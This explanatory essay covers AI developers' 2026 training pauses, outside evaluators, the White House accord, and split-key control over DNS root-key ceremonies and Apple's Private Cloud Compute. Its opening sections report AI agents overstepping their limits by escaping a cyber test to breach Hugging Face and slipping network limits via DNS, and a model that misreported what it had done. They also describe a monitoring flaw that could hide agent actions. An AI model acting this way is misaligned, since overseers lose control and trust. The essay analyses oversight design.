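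### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

On 7 August OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can devise new attacks on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if nobody plans to release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown that followed.

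Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research machines better and monitor more of what its models did. It estimated that the extra monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. The post did not identify who ordered the pause or mention the board's committee. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the large run went ahead on 28 August. Astra began reaching customers less than a week later.

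OpenAI also gave some of its staff a rule for when to stop an activity. If monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is well designed because the teams pause when in doubt and don't need an executive to agree first.

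### The September incident and an eleven-day pause

On 20 September an agent in training tried to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. It got past the network restrictions through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, drawing on OpenAI's report, says monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours.

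The 30-minute rule should have ended it much sooner if the alert had received the highest priority. OpenAI found that its monitoring had rated some similar cases as less serious than they were, so this alert may have received a lower priority. Reviewers had also sometimes assumed that an agent had failed to get out when it had got out but not found what it wanted. A rule that tells staff to stop when in doubt gives little protection against such errors, because staff can feel sure and still be wrong.

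OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the September incident.

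OpenAI said that the exercise had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But earlier in the year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs. Training had already been running again for three weeks when OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed.

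### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as retold in Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing demanding tasks without help, and it gave up less easily. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

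Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stops to ask at every obstacle is safe but not very useful. She said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, where it has often shown new models, so the decision probably hurt the company. But it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up less than a company with no other model to offer would have.

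Newspapers differed on whether OpenAI had delayed or abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the model as an example of "holding back models" when the company needs more time. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, wording that leaves unclear which decisions the committee sees.

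Researchers raised concerns, and managers acted on them without anyone outside the company forcing them to. OpenAI's announcements don't show the committee overruling the managers. Altman was publicly calling for a slower pace that September, so he and the researchers wanted similar things. Nobody yet knows what would happen if the committee halted a model that Altman and most of the staff wanted to release. They could threaten to leave again, but the threat would be less believable over one delayed model than it was in 2023.

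The law gave outsiders little leverage. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, a very small sum for OpenAI. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", for risks such as a model evading oversight. A training run that has not yet produced a usable model may fall largely outside it.

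### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, said the company would pause if a model became dangerous in specified ways before the matching safeguards were ready. Other developers published similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among their shared features.

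The third version of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead committed to publishing safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who had defended cutting off Windsurf, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped on its own while competitors raced ahead.

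Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next one and pauses for six. The world's most advanced model stays the same for three months. Then the second company, which may be less careful, overtakes the leader and keeps advancing. A pause by one company can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead, and a pause by a company in second place doesn't delay it at all.

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object to the change. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, thought the change understandable but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's managers also decide whether the company has a significant lead, and they have most reason to find the lead too small when competition is fiercest. A fixed promise was valuable partly because it would have bound the company at such a moment. But the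 promise was never as binding as it sounded, because Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, as it did.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had included a similar exception. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders can check whether a competitor has released such a model more easily than they can check the size of a lead.

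Anthropic did pause some work that summer, although its old promise to pause was no longer in force. On 31 August it reported that, after Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. As far as is publicly known, no outsider ordered this. Pausing selected environments is also much cheaper than stopping the training of a whole model, which the 2023 policy had provided for.

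### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged to do the same. Before then, outside testers had mostly examined finished models shortly before release, too late to notice a problem like the one on 20 September. Both companies now have evaluators, but the terms are very different.

| Evaluator and company | What it may see | What it may publish |
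|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of the models | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
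| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models, periods and questions agreed beforehand | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of earlier runs | Results on released models only, after redactions |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* is the main source for the terms at Anthropic. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic apparently wanted more say over what reviewers published but gave way during the negotiations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders read the material and report their conclusions.

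OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the evaluators may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but readers of Apollo's report will have trouble telling whether something was redacted for that reason.

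Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week pilot does not give it access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The pilot's bar on results about internal models is its most serious limit, because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models.

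METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and METR will choose what to look for. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies what happens inside models as they train. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work, though useful, is closer to consulting than to oversight.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He quotes three safety researchers who regard the new terms as a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why evaluators had to bargain over access that Altman had already promised. The three may well resent OpenAI, but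 the published terms support them on the main point. Their dismissal could also make other employees careful about what they tell Apollo.

None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Transluce comes closest because it can complain directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The board's trouble in 2023 was partly that it knew too little, and good evidence from an evaluator could help the committee decide when to use its power. METR has no such committee to turn to at Anthropic, as far as its published terms show, but it can tell the public more than Transluce can.

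### The White House accord, Illinois and the California lawsuit

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have helped to bring evaluators in. However, it lets the companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see and publish. An auditor who fears losing the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that refuses to renew an auditor's contract can still say it has kept its commitments.

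Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315, that makes audits compulsory from 2028. Anthropic changed its own policy in February, but a company can't end a legal duty that way. An auditor who finds that a company has broken its own rules can report it but can't stop a training run, so someone else would have to act. In less than two weeks, OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped all its most advanced training and then resumed it. A periodic audit would usually find such an episode long after it was over, though it could still establish whether staff had followed the 30-minute rule.

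California may test a stronger power first, through the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Bonta's office also negotiated the conditions for OpenAI's reorganisation, so he knows what the company promised about its committee. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, including some that Apollo and Transluce may never see. If the state won, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it trains its models, but that would take months or years, and the judge would probably need evaluators' advice on what to order.

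## Splitting control of a key: the Internet's root key and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An organisation can make a control harder to misuse by dividing it among several people so that none of them can use it alone. A *quorum rule* does this by requiring at least *k* of *n* keyholders to approve an action. A *transparency log* is a public record of the software versions a supplier has released, which its keeper can add to but not rewrite. The Internet's naming system has had a quorum rule since 2010, and Apple has used a log for its AI servers since 2024.

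### The key at the top of the naming system

The naming system, DNS, originally gave computers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send people who typed their bank's address to a copy of the bank's site. DNSSEC later added digital signatures that computers can check.

The signatures form a chain. The operator of an ending such as .org signs the records under it, and the *root zone*, the list of all the endings, contains a fingerprint of that operator's key. Verisign, an American company, signs the root zone with keys that need a new signature from the *root key* every three months. *Resolvers*, the computers that look up addresses for users, store the public half of the root key and accept any chain that starts with it. A thief who copied the private half could forge answers for any name on the Internet if he could also intercept his victims' traffic.

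ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates Internet names, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate IANA keeps the key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, as IANA's head, Kim Davies, explained in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (2020). Each site stores the key in *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant machines that can sign with a key without revealing it.

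### A signing ceremony

Each site has seven *cryptographic officers*, volunteers from the Internet's technical community. Nobody affiliated with ICANN, IANA or Verisign may serve. The 14 current officers come from 13 countries, according to the list in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. About four times a year, some of them travel to one of the sites for a ceremony:

1. The participants pass fingerprint and retina scanners and enter the locked facility. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* calls for at least a dozen people, including an administrator, an internal witness, three officers, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign.
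2. Two staff members open two safes. One contains the security modules, and the other contains the officers' deposit boxes.
3. Each officer unlocks a box with a metal key brought from home and takes out a smart card.
4. The administrator follows a published script and activates a module with three of the site's seven cards. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) prints in full. The protection comes from the cards and the guarded room.
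5. The module signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. The officers must stay for as long as it is active.
6. The staff lock everything away again, and IANA posts the video, the script and the software online.

IANA also streams the ceremony live, and anyone taking part may interrupt if something looks wrong.

Three officers need staff to open the building and the safes before they can sign anything, and staff need three cards to activate a module. Staff could drill open the deposit boxes, as IANA once did after two officers resigned, but the officers would see the damage. Davies said the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, since IANA can replace the root key if it knows someone has accessed it.

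Seven other people hold *recovery shares*, for use if a disaster destroys the modules at both sites. Any five of these shares can rebuild a key that decrypts the backups of the root key. The standard method for splitting a secret this way, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the secret is 7, for example, we can choose the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and give three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7 where it crosses the vertical axis, but one person can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require five shares, the method uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems also do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than five shares reveal nothing about the secret.

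Holders keep these shares themselves and must prove once a year that they still have them. Spare shares are useful because holders leave or die. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who held one from 2010, died in 2021, and his successor took over in 2022.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff upgrading a lock in El Segundo could not open the safe. The bolt did not move even with the right combination. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off defences built into the lock. Davies worried that the officers would have to fly home before the locksmith finished, leaving the ceremony without a quorum. They stayed, and the ceremony took place on 15 February. It was the first delay in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

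By April few officers could travel. Verisign's approved keys would last only until the end of June. Without new signatures, resolvers that check DNSSEC would have started rejecting answers in July, as Domain Incite explained. As a last resort, ICANN could have stopped signing the root zone, which would have kept addresses working but removed the protection against forgery.

ICANN's board approved a less drastic plan. Four officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them by courier to four staff members in California. On 23 April the staff opened the bags on camera while the officers watched by video and could object. The module signed nine months' worth of keys, so nobody would have to meet again before February 2021. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the February ceremony covered another nine months.

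When Davies first suggested on a mailing list that the credentials could be used without the officers present, Myasoedov (2020) replied that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. His concern was reasonable, because for one day employees of a single organisation could use four cards when three were enough. The seals, the recording and the officers watching remotely would probably have exposed any misuse, but those officers could not have stopped it by withdrawing their cards. Still, Davies had seen in planning the ceremony that scattering officers around the world to prevent collusion is "your worst enemy" when nobody can travel, and the alternative was an unsigned root zone or a widespread failure.

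### Changing the key

ICANN replaces the root key occasionally, and every resolver that checks signatures needs the new one. ICANN postponed the first change, planned for 2017, by a year because the data on whether resolvers were ready was unclear. The second took even longer to prepare. Wessels and Arends, in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, explain that the pandemic delayed it, and that IANA then dropped a key it had generated in 2023 because the maker of its security modules was ending support for them.

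IANA generated a replacement in April 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically do not trust a new key until they have detected it for 30 days, which gives people time to notice a fraudulent one. ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the key before the change.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan but that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to the Japanese registry JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and IANA intends to generate the next one in April. This planned replacement took 21 months from the new key's publication to its use. An emergency replacement would have to be much faster and would probably cut off more resolvers.

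### How many keyholders?

A quorum rule can fail in two ways. Corrupt keyholders may reach the threshold and misuse the control, which is capture, or too few keyholders may turn up, which is deadlock. If each of *n* holders is corrupt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of capture under a *k*-of-*n* rule is

P(capture) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

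where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. Take five holders, a 10% chance that each is corrupt and a threshold of three. The chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Four corrupt holders add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, for a total of about 0.0086.

Deadlock occurs when at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders are absent, so the same formula applies with absence in place of corruption. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being absent, and the last column adds a 5% chance that one government or employer secretly controls all five holders.

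| Approvals needed, out of five | Capture | Deadlock | Capture with a 5% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.050 |

Without common control of the keyholders, each extra approval required makes capture much less likely but deadlock much more likely. A 5% chance of common control keeps the risk of capture at 5% or more, however many approvals the rule requires. Increasing the number of holders to nine and the threshold to five would reduce the risk only from 5.8% to 5.1%, while keeping the original three-of-five rule and cutting the chance of common control to 1% would reduce it to 1.8%. A designer should therefore consider who employs, pays and can arrest the keyholders before how many there are.

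IANA requires three of seven officers for signing and five of seven key shares for recovery. On the table's assumptions, the signing rule has a 2.6% chance of capture and a 0.02% chance of deadlock, and the recovery rule has the reverse. The lower threshold suits signing because it has to happen every few months and an officer's card is useless outside a guarded room. Recovery should almost never happen, and its holders keep their shares at home, so a stricter rule makes sense. But only officers who attend a ceremony can help sign, and IANA tries to bring at least four. If each of four had a 10% chance of failing to appear, fewer than three would arrive about 5% of the time. In practice, officers have been far more reliable than that.

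The root key is less independent than the officers' nationalities suggest, because both sites and the staff are in the United States. An American order could close the buildings. Officers may also need an American visa, and IANA lists nobody from the United States among the seven for El Segundo. The American government could not easily forge a signature without officers noticing, but it could prevent a normal ceremony by refusing them entry. ICANN would then face the choice it faced in 2020. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from 2008, sketched an alternative in which several organisations would each hold a share of the key. If they were in different countries, no single government could shut them all down, though they would have to coordinate every signing.

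### Stopping and starting

The number of people who must approve a decision also determines how many can block it. If four of five people must approve a new model, any two can block it by refusing. If the model's permit expires, any two can also stop the model by declining to renew the permit.

There are good reasons to set separate thresholds for starting and stopping. Releasing a dangerous model or copying its weights can cause irreversible harm, so starting should need many approvals. When something is going wrong, two people may have to stop it before the others wake up. OpenAI's rule that staff pause after 30 minutes of doubt depends on the same reasoning.

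However, making a service easy to stop also makes that power easy to abuse. If any one of five holders can stop the service, there is a 41% chance that at least one corrupt holder can do so, as the table's first row shows. That person could demand money to leave the service running, or stop a product on launch day to help a competitor. A government could pressure one holder to shut down a chatbot during an election. Even if the holders are honest, other people will look for ways around them if they stop things too often.

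Making stops temporary can limit some of this. Suppose each of five holders may pause a model for 48 hours once a quarter and must publish a reason, while a longer stop needs more votes. One hostile holder could then interrupt the model for at most eight days a year, and all five acting in turn could interrupt it for 40.

A restart rule can also let a minority keep a model off indefinitely. If two of five keyholders can stop a model and four must agree to restart it, the two who stopped it can block a restart, because only three others remain. In general, if *s* of *n* keyholders can stop a model and *k* must approve a restart, the others can overrule those who stopped it only if *n* − *s* is at least *k*. With five keyholders and two needed to stop the model, three should be enough to restart it.

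Stopping a system or an update is also less disruptive when a working version remains available. ICANN could postpone its 2017 key change because resolvers still accepted the old key. A hospital can pause an update if the supplier keeps the earlier model available, but if it pauses the only model that summarises its notes, it has no model to do that work.

### How Private Cloud Compute works

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple wanted users to be able to send personal data to its servers without trusting its staff, so it relies on technical limits on what it can do with the data. The talk *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) distinguishes such limits from a company's promise about how it will handle data.

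Apple first publishes each release of the server software and records it in a transparency log. When a server starts, its hardware loads only software that Apple has signed and computes a *measurement*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware, producing an *attestation*. The iPhone compares the measurement with the log and encrypts its request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. If Apple's engineers installed a version that copied users' messages, phones would not send it anything unless Apple had recorded that version in the log, where researchers could find it.

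Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds two requirements. Staff must have no privileged way into a running server, even to fix a serious fault, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's data. The second requirement matters because a spy usually wants a particular person's messages. If he cannot steer that person's requests to a server he has broken into, he has to break into many servers, which makes him more likely to be noticed.

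Logs of this kind usually combine the codes for all their entries, pair by pair, into one code at the top. Changing an old entry would change the top code. To prove that a release is among a million entries, the keeper needs to supply only about 20 intermediate codes, because doubling 20 times gives just over a million. A dishonest keeper could still show one log to researchers and another to a particular phone, so people in different places need to compare top codes to detect this.

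Researchers can also examine the software itself. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Willison (2024), a developer, was most impressed by these guarantees and by outsiders' ability to check them.

The scheme still depends on Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that the company effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what the proof is worth to users. A critic whom Tsai (2024) quotes describes how Apple could cheat by certifying a key made outside the factory as belonging to a genuine Apple processor. A fake server could then attest to anything. A quorum rule requiring two or three organisations besides Apple to approve the certification of each new processor might help, but they would need to watch the factory closely enough to know what they were approving.

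### Similar services for other models

Other companies have built services on the same principle. In April 2025 Meta described Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp, and in November Google announced Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models. Both use attestation to let a user's device check a server before sending it data.

Researchers have also found ways to forge the proof. In October 2025 a team that included members from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The equipment costs less than $1,000, but the attacker needs physical access to the machine. Because the cloud company has that access, the attack weakens a hospital's protection against the company a good deal, and its protection against remote hackers only a little.

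Even a perfect attestation proves only which software and weights are running, not how the model will behave. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini and continue to run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute. An iPhone can check which release a server is running, but not how Google trained the underlying model. Apple's research tools don't reveal this either, because they run the software with demonstration models.

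Attestation could stop a company from showing auditors a clean model and selling a different one, though it would not reveal a hidden loyalty. The company could log a code for the audited weights without publishing the weights, and customers could check that they were getting the same model. If a model turned out to favour someone, investigators would also know from the log which customers had used that version and for how long.

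### Weights, prompts, chip permits and updates

A developer could encrypt a model's weights and have its security modules release the decryption key only after three of five approvals, and only to servers that prove they are running approved software. The five approvers might be the heads of security and research, a member of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, and two outside organisations. Five executives would be a poor choice because the chief executive could instruct or replace them all. The developer would also need recovery shares, since losing the key would mean losing the model. Even so, engineers need the weights every day for research, and a developer cannot cancel a stolen copy the way ICANN can cancel a stolen root key.

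System prompts are easier, because they are short and people can read them. A server could reject any prompt not signed by at least two of five reviewers, and add each accepted prompt to a public log. That would have blocked the edit one person made to Grok's prompt in May 2025, but to prevent the July incident the server would also have had to check text arriving from other programs. A hospital or software firm that didn't want to publish its prompts could log a cryptographic hash of each one and show the text to an auditor later. The hospital could also appoint one of the reviewers. For a public chatbot, all five reviewers will usually work for the company that runs it, so the rule gives little protection against the company's owner.

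For chip permits, the natural keyholders are the seller's government, the buyer's government and a third institution that both accept. Under a two-of-three rule, neither government alone could issue or refuse a permit. The multi-party chip designs that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe would make this rule enforceable in hardware. Meeting to sign each permit would be difficult, because a permit office would have to deal with millions of chips, whereas IANA's officers sign only a handful of keys. The three holders could instead meet every quarter to approve a working key that issues permits automatically, as IANA's officers use the root key to approve Verisign's. But whoever held the working key could issue permits alone for three months, or stop issuing them. It is also unclear which institution Washington and Beijing would both trust.

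Updates may be the most promising use of split control. The hospital's software could reject a new version of a model until it had been in a public log for, say, 30 days, as resolvers wait before trusting a new root key. The supplier, the hospital and an independent tester would also each have to sign it. Two of the three signatures could be enough to return to the previous version. The waiting period works well alongside a staged release. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, but a supplier that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be tempted to call every update urgent. The supplier would also have to pay to keep the old model running during the wait. A large hospital group could perhaps insist on these terms, and if it published its signatures, a village clinic that could not insist on them itself could follow the group's decisions.
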